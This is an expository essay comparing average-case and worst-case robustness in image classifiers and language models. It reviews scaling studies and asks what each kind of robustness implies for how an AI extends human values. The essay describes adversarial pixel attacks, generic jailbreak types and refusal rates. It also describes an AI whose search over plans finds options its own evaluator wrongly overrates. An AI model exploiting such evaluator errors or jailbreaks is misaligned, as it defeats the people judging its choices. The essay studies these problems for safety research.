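# Average-case and worst-case robustness as AI models scale, and what each implies for extrapolating human values

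## Two kinds of robustness and the question about an AI's values

Robustness is the degree to which a model keeps performing well when its inputs differ from its training data. Researchers measure it in two ways. Average-case robustness is a model's performance on typical inputs from a new source, such as photographs from a different website or questions from a new group of users. Worst-case robustness, or adversarial robustness, is its performance on the most damaging inputs within some allowed set. As developers have built larger models and trained them on more data, average-case robustness has improved a good deal, but worst-case robustness has improved much less.

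The difference is familiar in computer security, and it also matters in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. An AI can learn something about human values from human judgements, but people have only judged things they know. A superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any person at nearly all intellectual work, would come up with options that nobody has judged, and it would have to use its values to rank them too. Whether anyone could trust the ranking depends on which kind of robustness the ranking requires.

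### Ordinary inputs and attacks

CLIP, an image-recognition model from OpenAI, learned from 400 million pairs of images and text. It classifies a photograph by comparing it with a short description of each category ("a photo of a dog") and picking the closest match. Earlier models were less accurate on new kinds of photograph, and *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) reported that CLIP closed up to 75% of that gap. Such a change in the inputs, which nobody designed to cause errors, is called a natural distribution shift.

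*Enhancing CLIP Robustness via Cross-Modality Alignment* (Zhu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports the accuracy of one of the smaller CLIP models. The model scored 62.1% on ImageNet, a standard test with a thousand categories, and 55.0% on ImageNet-V2, a set of new photographs that other researchers gathered by following the original procedure. It scored 65.3% on ImageNet-R, which contains artistic renditions of the objects, but that test has fewer categories, so guessing correctly is somewhat easier.

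Then they attacked the same pictures. A digital image stores the red, green and blue levels of each pixel as numbers from 0 to 255, and the attack could change each number by at most one, which is too little to see. Accuracy fell to 1.1% on ImageNet, 0.8% on ImageNet-V2 and 6.1% on ImageNet-R. The method, projected gradient descent, uses the model's internals to work out whether raising or lowering each number slightly would increase the model's error. It then moves all the numbers in the harmful direction, trims any change that exceeds the limit, and repeats, in this case ten times. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020) explains that random noise must be very strong to fool most neural networks, while a tiny change in the right direction fools them on virtually any input.

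The larger CLIP model averaged 69.6% on the shifted test sets, compared with 47.6% for the smaller one. Under attack, the larger model averaged 4.8% and the smaller one 3.0%. Because of similar results, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) describes worst-case robustness as a measure of progress "orthogonal to performance", meaning that it can stay flat while ordinary accuracy rises.

The nearest equivalent for language models is a test of refusals. Developers train chatbots to decline certain requests, such as those for help with a cyberattack, and to answer the rest. Recent models mostly do this when the request is plain. Anthropic reports that its Claude Opus 5 gave harmless responses to single harmful requests at a high rate and seldom refused benign ones. A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to do what it was trained to refuse. It may set up a role-play, bury the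 request in a very long text, or append a string of gibberish. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of the time on a collection of jailbreaks seeking help with cyberattacks, and that its successor, GPT-6 Astra, refused 91.5% of the time. OpenAI attributes the improvement to new training techniques, so it is poor evidence about the effect of size alone. Subtracting OpenAI's figures from Anthropic's would not measure the gap between performance on plain requests and on jailbreaks, because the two companies tested different models on different requests.

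Researchers often report an attack's success rate instead. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) defines this rate for a classifier as the share of initially correct answers that the attack turns into errors. CLIP's fall from 62.1% to 1.1% is a success rate of about 98%. For a language model, the rate is usually the share of attempts that succeed, which would be 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra if everything short of a refusal counts as a success. Zimmerli and colleagues count ImageNet-R as an attack, while Zhu and colleagues use the same pictures to test distribution shift. The pictures belong with natural shift, because nobody chose them by searching for the errors of the model under test.

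### Average-case and worst-case error

Average-case error is an expectation:

$$R_{\text{avg}}(h)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\ell(h(x),y)\big]$$

Here $x$ is an input, $y$ is the correct answer, and $h(x)$ is the answer given by the model $h$. The loss $\ell$ measures how wrong that answer is; in the simplest version it is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. $\mathcal{D}$ is the probability distribution of the pairs $(x, y)$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over that distribution. With the simple loss, $R_{\text{avg}}$ is the error rate, which is 45% for the smaller CLIP model on ImageNet-V2. Natural distribution shift changes only $\mathcal{D}$ in this formula.

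Worst-case error puts a maximum inside the average:

$$R_{\text{worst}}(h)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\ \ell(h(x+\delta),y)\Big]$$

The new symbols are $\delta$, a change to the input, and $\Delta$, the set of changes that the attacker may make. For each picture, the maximum picks out the allowed change with the highest loss. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, call the two quantities standard risk and adversarial risk. An average over pictures survives in the second formula, which is why CLIP can have a worst-case accuracy of 1.1% instead of simply failing. Where the requirement is that a model should never fail on any input whatever, the outer average goes too:

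$$\max_{x\in A}\ \ell(h(x),y(x))$$

$A$ is the set of all allowed inputs and $y(x)$ is the correct answer for $x$. A model is not worst-case robust if it gives a wrong answer to even one input in $A$.

A few thousand random examples give a good estimate of the average case, but finding the worst case takes a search, and a weak search makes a model look safer than it is. In *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models*, Wang, Jia and colleagues (2024) attacked a CLIP model that scored 63.4% on unaltered ImageNet pictures, allowing each pixel value to move by up to 8. Attacks prepared on a different model left accuracy between 61% and 63%. Attacks that could only query CLIP lowered it to about 41%. With full access to the model's internals, three of the four methods lowered it to zero. The model and the allowed pixel changes were the same throughout, so the first two results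 reflected the weakness of the attacks more than the robustness of CLIP. The same caution applies to OpenAI's 91.5%, which is an average over a fixed collection of jailbreaks, because a person who can write anything and try again needs only one that works.

The standard way to improve worst-case robustness is adversarial training. For each training example, the procedure finds a damaging change and then adjusts the model to answer correctly despite it. In *Robust CLIP*, Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) describe the original CLIP as "completely non-robust" and propose a way to retrain it on attacked images. When Zhu and colleagues tested a model retrained this way, its accuracy on ImageNet under attack was 14.0%, up from 1.1%, but its accuracy on unaltered images fell from 62.1% to 50.4%.

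Scale here means model size, the amount of training data and the amount of computation used in training. Adversarial training changes the training method, so its effects are separate from those of scale. The time a language model spends reasoning before it answers is separate from both, because a developer can increase it without retraining the model.

### What the attacker may do

A worst-case figure means little without the set $\Delta$ or $A$ it refers to. For images, this set usually allows only tiny changes, because the correct answer stays the same if no pixel changes by more than a step or two. Without a limit, an attacker could replace a cat with a dog, and a model that then answered "dog" would be right. But the limit is a convenience for researchers, and real attackers need not respect it. Resistance to tiny changes is necessary for robustness in the wider sense, but far from sufficient.

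Jailbreaks have no such limit. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that a harmful output is unacceptable whatever the input was, so any text is a legitimate attack. This gives the model far more to withstand and also makes the researcher's task harder. Text is discrete, which makes the gradient methods that work so well on pixels less effective, and "harmful" has no formal definition for a program to maximise. Rando and colleagues report that people still found stronger jailbreaks than automatic search did. The measured worst case is therefore likely to be further from the true one for language models than for image classifiers.

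The set is even larger when the input is a plan that an AI is considering, because it contains every course of action the AI could describe, including actions that would transform the world beyond recognition. A commenter on the essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, which discusses adversarial examples and AI alignment, raised a problem this creates for adversarial training. The method requires a list of permitted attacks, and for a superintelligence searching over ways to arrange the universe, that list would have to include everything. It also requires correct answers for the attacked examples. An altered image keeps the original's correct answer, but humans have not rated any plan similar to a radically new one.

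### The question about values

To train a language model on human preferences, developers commonly ask people to compare pairs of its answers. A reward model learns to predict which answer people will prefer, and developers then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. A reward model is one kind of evaluator, which is anything that scores options as better or worse. Other evaluators include the value network in a Go program, which estimates the chance of winning from a given position, and an AI's own judgement of its plans.

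All this feedback concerns options that people can inspect and more or less understand. A superintelligence might propose medical treatments, political institutions or ways of life that no human has thought of. Its evaluator would score each one, because a scoring function returns a number for any input it can read, even nonsense. Value extrapolation is the task of extending human values to such options. We don't yet know whether the scores would still reflect what people would have reason to care about.

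The formulas apply here almost unchanged. Let $x$ be an option, $h(x)$ the evaluator's score for it, $y$ how good the option really is, and $\ell$ the distance between $h(x)$ and $y$. If the new options resemble new photographs, unfamiliar but not selected for being misjudged, the average-case formula describes the evaluator's error, and the relevant evidence is the improvement that larger models have shown under natural shift. If the options resemble attacks, the worst-case formula, which takes the maximum error, applies, and the relevant evidence is the much weaker trend in worst-case robustness.

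The second case can arise without a human attacker. The attack on CLIP searches for inputs with a high error. An AI choosing a plan searches for options with a high score, and an option can score high because the evaluator overrates it. Much of the disagreement is about how often the AI's search would end at such an error. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* raises the worry that a function that judges actions correctly on nearly all natural inputs may still be unsafe as the guide for an enormous search over unnatural ones. The essay also offers a reason for optimism. Image generators produce convincing faces, nostrils included, although no programmer listed nostrils as a requirement, and perhaps a model could absorb human values in all their detail in the same way.

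The essay recounts a 2018 exchange in which the alignment researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano disagreed about whether the worst case can be fixed. Yudkowsky expected that models trained by gradient descent, the standard method, would keep odd regions of error ("squiggles") that a powerful intelligence could find, and that more computing power alone would not remove them. Christiano guessed that getting every altered image right takes a bigger model than getting most of them right, and that adversarial training would probably succeed with enough capacity and data. His prediction relied on both scale and adversarial training, so evidence that scale does little by itself does not contradict it.

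There are also cases in between. Rice, Bair and colleagues, in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, join the two extremes with a single formula:

$$\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim\mu}\big[\ell(h(x+\delta),y)^{q}\big]\Big)^{1/q}$$

Here $\mu$ is a probability distribution over the possible changes, and $q$ controls how much the largest losses count. At $q=1$ the formula gives the average loss over random changes. As $q$ grows, the largest losses count for more, and in the limit the formula gives the maximum loss. Suppose that one change in 10,000 causes an error, with a loss of 1, and the rest cause no loss. The formula gives 0.0001 at $q=1$, 0.1 at $q=4$, and 1 in the limit. Robey and colleagues instead set a tolerance for the fraction of changes that cause errors. The same model passes if the tolerance is one in 1,000 and fails if it is one in 100,000.

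An AI's choice among plans could likewise fall anywhere between a random draw and an exhaustive search. Optimisation pressure is how strongly a system selects for high-scoring options. An AI applies a little pressure when it drafts ten plans and carries out the highest-scoring one, and far more when it refines billions of plans against the same evaluator. Drafting ten plans might never expose an error in the evaluator that the larger search finds every time.

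## Studies of accuracy on naturally shifted data

Most of the evidence that larger models cope better with natural shift comes from image classification, where researchers can download hundreds of trained models and run them all on the same pictures. They test each model on the ordinary ImageNet test set and on a shifted set with the same categories, such as ImageNet-V2. They then plot each model as a point, with ordinary accuracy on the horizontal axis and shifted accuracy on the vertical axis. Almost every model falls below the diagonal, which means it is less accurate on the shifted set. People score about the same on both sets, so the new pictures are not simply harder.

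### Effective robustness

Shifted accuracy alone can mislead when two models differ in general ability. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, compare a model that falls from 80% to 75% with one that falls from 90% to 76%. The second gets slightly more of the shifted pictures right, yet the shift cost it almost three times as much. To separate the two effects, they measure effective robustness, which is a model's accuracy on shifted data beyond what its ordinary accuracy would predict:

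$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_2(f)-\beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f))$$

Here $\mathrm{acc}_1(f)$ is the ordinary accuracy of the model $f$, and $\mathrm{acc}_2(f)$ is its shifted accuracy. The baseline $\beta$ gives the shifted accuracy expected of a standard model, meaning one with no special protection against shifts, at a given ordinary accuracy. The researchers find $\beta$ by fitting a line through the points for standard models, so a standard model has a $\rho$ close to zero.

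One large value of $\rho$ comes from ImageNet-Sketch, a set of black-and-white drawings of the ImageNet categories. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, trained a version of CLIP that scored 68.3% on ImageNet and 44.8% on the drawings. Models trained only on ImageNet that score 68.3% there typically get about 14% of the drawings right. So $\beta(68.3\%)$ is about 14%, and $\rho$ is 44.8 − 14, or roughly 31 percentage points. Judged only by its 23.5-point drop from ImageNet to the drawings, this model would seem fragile.

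A model can also improve on shifted data with no effective robustness. If its ordinary accuracy rises and its point moves up the line, it classifies more shifted pictures correctly while $\rho$ stays at zero. Its average-case robustness has improved, because average-case robustness is accuracy on shifted data. Much of the improvement from scaling image classifiers is of this kind.

### What the line looked like before CLIP

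Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. Of these, 78 were standard models and 86 used techniques meant to make them robust, such as adversarial training or training on altered copies of the pictures. On natural shifts like ImageNet-V2, most of the techniques gave almost no improvement beyond what a model's ordinary accuracy predicted. More training data was the main exception, and in 2020 even that helped only a little. One large model trained on 300 million Google images lost 7.5 points of accuracy on ImageNet-V2, where the trend among standard models predicted a loss of 8.6. Another model with access to the same images did slightly worse than the trend predicted.

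The techniques had worked on their designers' tests, which mostly used synthetic changes such as noise, blur, artificial fog and adversarial attacks. Taori and colleagues checked whether success on those tests predicted effective robustness on ImageNet-V2. The correlation was 0.24 for noise and similar corruptions and −0.05 for adversarial attacks, where 1 would be perfect prediction and 0 none. A model's resistance to attacks was therefore practically useless for predicting how it would do on new photographs, which is early and fairly direct evidence that a model can have one kind of robustness without the other.

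Some adversarially trained models were exceptions. On ImageNet-R, the set of artistic renditions, one had an effective robustness of 22.7 points. Adversarially trained models also had positive effective robustness on a video test that scored each model on the worst frame among near-identical neighbours. But on one of the two video sets, they had lost so much accuracy overall that ordinary models still did better on the worst frames.

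Another test set, ImageNet-A, contains unaltered photographs chosen because a particular model, a ResNet-50, had misclassified them. Models weaker than the ResNet-50 scored close to chance. For models above its level, each additional point of accuracy on ImageNet came with at least eight more points on ImageNet-A. Later models thus improved easily on a fixed set of one model's mistakes, which is quite a different test from a new attack on each model.

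Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) then tested how general the straight line was in *Accuracy on the Line*. They trained and tested more than 3,000 models, from modern neural networks to decades-old methods such as nearest neighbours, which labels a picture by finding the most similar ones in the training set. For 219 ImageNet models tested on ImageNet-V2, the line accounted for 99.6% of the variation in shifted accuracy. For satellite images taken in later years, with each model scored on the region where it did worst, the line accounted for 98.4%. The plots stretch both axes near 0% and 100%, which makes the line straighter. Making the models larger, training them for longer, or giving them anywhere from 1% to 80% of the training pictures only moved them along the line.

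Some shifts had no such line. In a test on breast-tissue slides, models that all scored 95% on slides from familiar hospitals scored anywhere from 50% (chance) to 95% on slides from a hospital absent from the training data. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) later showed that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can reverse the trend, so that models with better ordinary accuracy do worse after the shift. A high score on familiar data is good evidence of how well a model will do under many natural shifts, but it is not a guarantee.

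Miller and colleagues also offer a small mathematical model of why the line appears. Picture two categories as two clouds of points in a space of $d$ dimensions, centred on opposite sides of the origin, with spread $\sigma$. The shift multiplies the distance between the centres by $\alpha$, multiplies the spread by $\gamma$, and also moves the centres by an amount $b$ in a random direction. For any linear classifier, with probability at least $1-p$ over the choice of direction,

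$$\left|\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_2)-\frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_1)\right|\le\frac{b}{\gamma\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{2\log(2/p)}{d}}$$

The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts an accuracy into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes about 1.28. The right-hand side shrinks as the number of dimensions grows, which leaves a straight line with slope $\alpha/\gamma$. With a slope of 0.7, a classifier's accuracy would fall from 90% before the shift to about 81.5% after it, or from 99% to about 95%.

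The proof requires the direction of the shift to be independent of the classifier, a condition that matters a good deal for the question about values. In a space of many dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to the one the classifier relies on, so the shift does little harm. Miller and colleagues point out that an adversary who knows the models can choose the direction instead, and then models with the same ordinary accuracy may perform very differently. A search for plans that an AI's own evaluator scores highly breaks the same condition, so these orderly plots are weak evidence about the results of such a search.

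### CLIP and the variety of its training data

CLIP was the first model to score far above the line on many natural shifts at once. Most ImageNet models lose about 12 points on ImageNet-V2, while the original CLIP models lost about 6. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tried to find out which of five differences from earlier models was responsible: the number of training images, the kinds of image, the use of text during training, the use of text to describe the categories at test time, or the training objective, which rewards matching each image to its own caption. CLIP's developers had already found that the model's size and architecture made no difference to its effective robustness.

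A popular explanation for CLIP's robustness was that it learned from text. To test this, Fang and colleagues recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet training images. They trained some models on the images and this text using CLIP's method, and others on the same images with plain category labels. The models trained with text stayed roughly on the earlier trend line between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy on shifted data. The best of them scored 31.5% on ImageNet and only 2.7% on the sketches, so CLIP's method gave no extra robustness when the images came from ImageNet.

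Fang and colleagues also ran an experiment with 15 million captioned images from a more varied collection. They trained a model on the images alone, then assigned categories by searching the captions for category names, without using a language model at any stage. The model did about as well as one trained with CLIP's method on the same data. They conclude that the diversity of the training images was the main cause of CLIP's robustness and that the other four factors contributed little or nothing. Captions helped indirectly, by letting developers use hundreds of millions of varied images that nobody had labelled.

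The effect of adding training images depends on their variety as well as their number. Adding more images of the same kind improves ordinary accuracy, and shifted accuracy rises with it, but adding new kinds of images can raise shifted accuracy further. Size and variety usually increase together, because the usual way to collect 400 million images is to take whatever is on the web, but the experiments indicate that most of CLIP's gain came from variety.

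### Had the models already seen the shifted pictures?

If CLIP's accuracy on shifted data comes from the variety of its training data, its scores may reflect familiarity more than robustness. The web is full of sketches, paintings, and blurred photographs, so a set of drawings may not be a new kind of input for CLIP, as it is for a model trained on ImageNet's photographs.

The version of CLIP in the worked example came from an experiment that tested this objection. CLIP's own training images are not public, so Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues used LAION-400M, an open collection of about 400 million captioned web images. They found near-duplicates of 3.1% of the ImageNet-Sketch drawings in LAION-400M, and of 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. A CLIP model got 69% of the duplicated drawings right and 35% of those with no close counterpart, so familiarity clearly helped.

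They then removed every training image that resembled a test drawing more closely than any ImageNet training image did, which eliminated 8.3 million of about 200 million images. When they retrained CLIP from scratch on the rest, its accuracy on the drawings fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. The line predicts about 14%, so removing the similar images reduced CLIP's lead over the prediction from about 36 points to about 31.

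That did not settle the objection, because the experiment removed only images that resembled test images. A sketch of a dog was removed if it looked like a test sketch of a dog, but sketches of other things stayed in. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) tested this more strictly in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*. They labelled 19,000 web images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, and used most of them to train a classifier to sort other images the same way. They applied it to the data left in the earlier experiment after images resembling any of six test sets had been removed. At least 6.4% of those images, about 12 million, were still renditions such as sketches and paintings.

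They then trained CLIP only on 57 million web images that the classifier had labelled natural, and it performed markedly worse on renditions. They call the earlier impression of generalisation an "illusion". That seems too strong given the first experiment, because a model that has seen drawings of cats and photographs of dogs and then recognises a drawing of a dog has still generalised, by combining two things it knew. The second experiment indicates that CLIP is a good deal worse at handling a style it has never seen. This second result is more relevant to value extrapolation, at least if a superintelligence's options would be new in kind and not just new combinations of familiar elements.

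Another way to answer the objection is to use pictures that the web is unlikely to contain. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) observed in *LAION-C* that an older test of noise, blur and fog had stopped being informative because web images already include all of these. They invented six stranger distortions, each with five strengths. One rebuilds the picture as a mosaic of small unrelated pictures, another cuts it into bent vertical strips, and a third covers it with stickers. The researchers tuned the harshest level so that either people or a mid-sized model could only guess.

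A large CLIP-based model correctly sorted 99.8% of the undistorted pictures into 16 broad categories, but only 45.2% of the mosaics and 24.6% of the stickered pictures. A model trained on the distortions themselves scored 80.6% and 67.4%, so the distorted pictures still contained enough information for higher accuracy.

Li and colleagues compared 58 models with 19 people, who saw each picture for two and a half seconds in a darkened laboratory. The best models matched the best person on mosaics, strips and glitches, except on the most extreme strips, where people did better. On the other three distortions, the best models did far better. A few years earlier, people had done better than every model on tests of this type.

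These distortions are synthetic, and Taori and colleagues found that synthetic tests predict performance on natural shifts poorly, so LAION-C does not by itself show that models handle new real-world conditions. It does make it hard to argue that the whole gain comes from remembering training data. Together, the experiments show a real improvement on inputs unlike any in the training data. The improvement is smaller than the headline scores on sketches and renditions suggest, and nobody has a good estimate of its size for kinds of input that the training data lack.

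### Whether the errors have become more human

Two models with the same accuracy can make different mistakes. If larger models erred on the same cases as people, their judgements on unfamiliar cases would be easier to predict, and we might hope they had learned the concepts people use. There is some evidence that they do err on the same cases, but it depends heavily on the measure used.

One measure is shape bias. Researchers make pictures in which shape and texture conflict, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin, and record which of the two a model names. Shape bias is the proportion of answers that match the shape, out of those that match either the shape or the texture. People score about 96%. Ordinary ImageNet models score only 20% to 30%, so they mostly go by texture. Dehghani, Djolonga and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters*, reported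 87% for ViT-22B, the highest figure for any model up to then.

ViT-22B's size and training data were both exceptional, so its results cannot show which was responsible. It learned from about four billion images, thousands of times as many as ImageNet supplies. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021), in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, had already found signs that data mattered. They compared models with 90 people on 17 sets of altered pictures, and the best models equalled or beat the people on most of them. The models still tended to make mistakes on different pictures from the people, but in many cases the overlap grew when the training set was ten to a thousand times larger. This suggests that data matters, though the result covers only "many cases" and the models also differed in other respects.

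The overlap in mistakes needs a correction for chance, since two observers who are both usually right will agree often whatever they do. The standard correction is

$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the proportion of pictures on which the two are both right or both wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the proportion expected if their errors were unrelated. Suppose a person and a model each score 80%. By chance they would coincide on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68% of pictures. If they actually coincide on 80%, then $\kappa$ is 0.12 / 0.32, or about 0.38. A value of 1 would mean that they fail on exactly the same pictures.

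On LAION-C, Li and colleagues found values between 0 and 0.4 for people and models, the same range that Geirhos and colleagues had reported for older models. Li and colleagues conclude that the newer models had become more accurate without becoming more human-like, and suspect that these models use cues people ignore, such as pixels in the background. This does not contradict the 87% figure, because a model can prefer shape to texture when the two conflict and still misclassify different pictures than a person would.

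This result is less reassuring than the accuracy scores for an AI that evaluates plans. People check an AI's judgement partly by looking where they would expect to make mistakes. If the AI's errors lie elsewhere, those checks will miss many of them, even when the AI is more accurate than a person on average.

### Language and multimodal models

Comparable plots are scarce for recent language models, in part because developers rarely disclose the training data, so outsiders cannot tell which tests are ordinary and which are shifted. Researchers more often vary the question and see whether the answer changes. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) describes one such experiment with reworded multiple-choice questions. On average, a model gave the same answer to every wording for 70% to 85% of the questions. When wordings with the same meaning get different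 answers, at least one answer is wrong, so a model that had to be right on every wording could score at most 70% to 85%, whatever its average accuracy across wordings.

Deliberately tricky questions now separate people from models much less than they once did. SimpleBench has over 200 multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, many of them written to mislead a model that answers from memory. Nine people without specialist knowledge averaged 83.7%. On the benchmark's website, the claim that this average beat every model tested, including Claude Fable at 81.9%, is now crossed out. The human sample was also too small for a difference of about two points to mean much.

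The most informative recent test combines small variations with repetition. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 544 questions, made up of 136 simple tasks in four versions each. The versions of a task differ in wording, objects or layout (Faisal 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). In one question, the model has to count the coffee mugs at the front of a photograph that have no steam rising from them. Of the 18 models tested, the five best answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try and could solve every task given several tries.

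The stricter score counts a task as passed only if the model gets all four versions right on repeated attempts. The five best models averaged 85.8% on this score, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Across all 18 models, the gap between what a model could do given several tries and what it did every time ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. The models differ in size, training and much else, so this spread does not measure the effect of scale.

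In outline, the strict score is

$$\frac{1}{136}\sum_{i=1}^{136}\ \min_{j,r}\ c_{ijr}$$

where $c_{ijr}$ is 1 if the model answers version $j$ of task $i$ correctly on attempt $r$, and 0 if it does not. The minimum picks out the worst answer within each task, and the sum then averages over tasks. Worst-case accuracy under attack has the same form, but an attacker searches a vast set of changes afresh for each model. Here the set is a handful of versions that people wrote in advance, and nobody adjusted them to suit each model's weaknesses. The result is stricter than an average and much more lenient than a worst case.

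Repetition alone explains some of the fall from 97% to 86%. A model that gets a random 3% of answers wrong will get four in a row right only 89% of the time, and longer runs less often.

Kelly and colleagues also kept a starting question only if at least one of five models from the first half of 2026 had got it wrong at least once in four tries, so single-try accuracy on ordinary easy questions is probably higher than 96% to 98%. This filter is somewhat like the one used for ImageNet-A and has the same weakness, which is that the questions it selects may soon stop being hard for later models.

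*Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that 73% of the remaining errors came from misperceiving an image, including 31% from misjudging a position, direction or path and 23% from miscounting objects. Images accompany 316 of the 544 questions (58%), so they account for more than their share of the errors. Longer reasoning before answering helped much less with images than with text and symbols, presumably because a model that misreads an image then reasons from the misreading.

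Google DeepMind is running a public contest until December 15, with $50,000 in prizes, for everyday questions that current models still get wrong. Contestants can try a question, see whether the models fail, and try another, which makes the contest a slow search for errors. The questions it finds will therefore be better evidence of the models' weak points than of their typical performance.

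## Controlled experiments on attacks, model size and reasoning time

To isolate the effect of model size on worst-case robustness, researchers have to attack models that differ in little else. Several groups have done this with image classifiers and language models, and increasing size improved robustness most reliably when training also included attacks.

### Image classifiers trained on attacked pictures

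Most of the work on images uses CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten categories such as cat, ship and truck. The best classifiers get nearly all the unaltered pictures right. In the standard test, an attack may change each pixel value by up to 8, and a model gets credit for a picture only if it still classifies it correctly under all four attack methods. Researchers usually prepare a model for this test with adversarial training, which takes a lot of computation because it has to attack the training pictures repeatedly as the model changes.

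Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, trained 320 classifiers this way to find out how much robustness extra computation buys. The models had between 36 million and 266 million parameters, which are the adjustable numbers that a model learns. The researchers also varied the strength of the training attacks, the length of training, and whether the model could learn from a million computer-generated pictures. They grouped the runs by total computation, took the most robust model in each group and fitted a curve:

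$$\text{accuracy under attack}=C\times F^{\alpha}$$

Here $F$ is the number of arithmetic operations in training, $C$ is a constant, and $\alpha$, which determines how quickly accuracy grows, had a fitted value of 0.01. Ten times as much computation therefore multiplies accuracy by $10^{0.01}$, or about 1.023, which would raise 60% to 61.4%. Going from 60% to 90% would take about $4\times10^{17}$ times as much computation, but this estimate is very rough because the runs covered only a hundredfold range of computation and the researchers give $\alpha$ to just two decimal places.

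The curve may also be too pessimistic. The best of the 320 models scored 60.14%, although other researchers had already reached 71%. One run followed a published recipe that had originally scored 63.58%, but it reached only 59.92%, and a careful check of the code did not explain the gap. Debenedetti and colleagues also found that model size mattered more when the extra pictures were available, which suggests that a shortage of data had limited the larger models.

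Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, supplied far more data. They used image generators to make training sets of up to 100 million pictures, trained models of 6 million to 316 million parameters on them, and fitted this formula:

$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^{a}}+\frac{B}{D^{b}}+E$$

$L$ is the model's loss, which combines its errors on attacked and unaltered pictures. $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training pictures, and the other letters are fitted constants. The first term shrinks as the model grows and the second shrinks as the data grows, so a huge model trained on little data still has a large second term. $E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited model size and data. In the full version, $B$ and $E$ also depend on how realistic the generated pictures are.

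The researchers could use the formula to work out the best combination of model size and data for a given amount of computation. With the same computation as the previous leading method, a model with 79 million parameters scored 71.59% under attack, about a percentage point more than the older model, which had 267 million. The older method had used too large a model and too little data for that amount of computation. With more computation, the score under attack rose to 73.71%, a record at the time, and the score on unaltered pictures was 93.68%.

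Scale helped these models, but Bartoldson and colleagues expected the gains to slow and then stop near 90%. They estimated that matching human performance would take about $10^{30}$ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time. Their record model used a little over $10^{21}$, roughly a billionth as much.

A ceiling of 90% could mean the classifiers have a permanent weakness, or that some of the attacked pictures have no right answer. To find out, three members of the team looked at the 2,629 attacked pictures, out of 10,000, that their best model had got wrong. Their average accuracy was 90.46%, very close to the projected ceiling, assuming they would have got the other 7,371 right. They classed 727 of the pictures as invalid, meaning that the original object was no longer recognisable. In 39% of the invalid pictures, the attack had produced a clear image of something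 else, and most of the human and machine judges gave the same answer as the model. With the invalid pictures removed, the model scored 79.49% and the people 96.46%.

Three judges from one research team are a small sample. The 90% also measures human accuracy on images altered to fool the model. Nobody can run the same kind of search on a person, and people's own worst-case accuracy could be lower. Still, the result shows that a fixed limit on pixel changes does not always preserve the correct answer, so some of the model's apparent errors come from labels that no longer fit the altered images.

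A larger project suggests that the CIFAR-10 curves do not set a general limit. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) describes AdvXL, which applied adversarial training to ImageNet with about a billion parameters and five billion training examples. The model scored 83.9% on unaltered pictures and 71% under attack, the latter over ten points better than earlier work. The attack could change each pixel value by at most 4, half the CIFAR-10 limit, so the 71% is not comparable with the scores above.

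### Language models without adversarial training

The most thorough controlled study of language models is *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, by Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025). They chose the Pythia family because its ten models share a design and were trained on the same text, about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They also tested Qwen2.5, a more capable family trained on up to 18 trillion tokens, though its developers disclose less about the training.

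Most of the experiments used classification, because a program can check exactly whether an attack on a classifier has worked. The researchers turned Pythia models into classifiers by replacing the part that produces text with one that picks between two answers, then trained them on 20,000 examples of each task. The classifiers ranged from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. Two of the six classification tasks were recognising spam emails and telling positive film reviews from negative ones (the IMDB task). In two more, the model chose which of a pair of chatbot conversations was more helpful, or less harmful. The other two were mechanical tasks, checking whether two passwords matched and deciding which of two words was longer. In a seventh task, the researchers measured whether chat versions of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters, kept refusing harmful requests.

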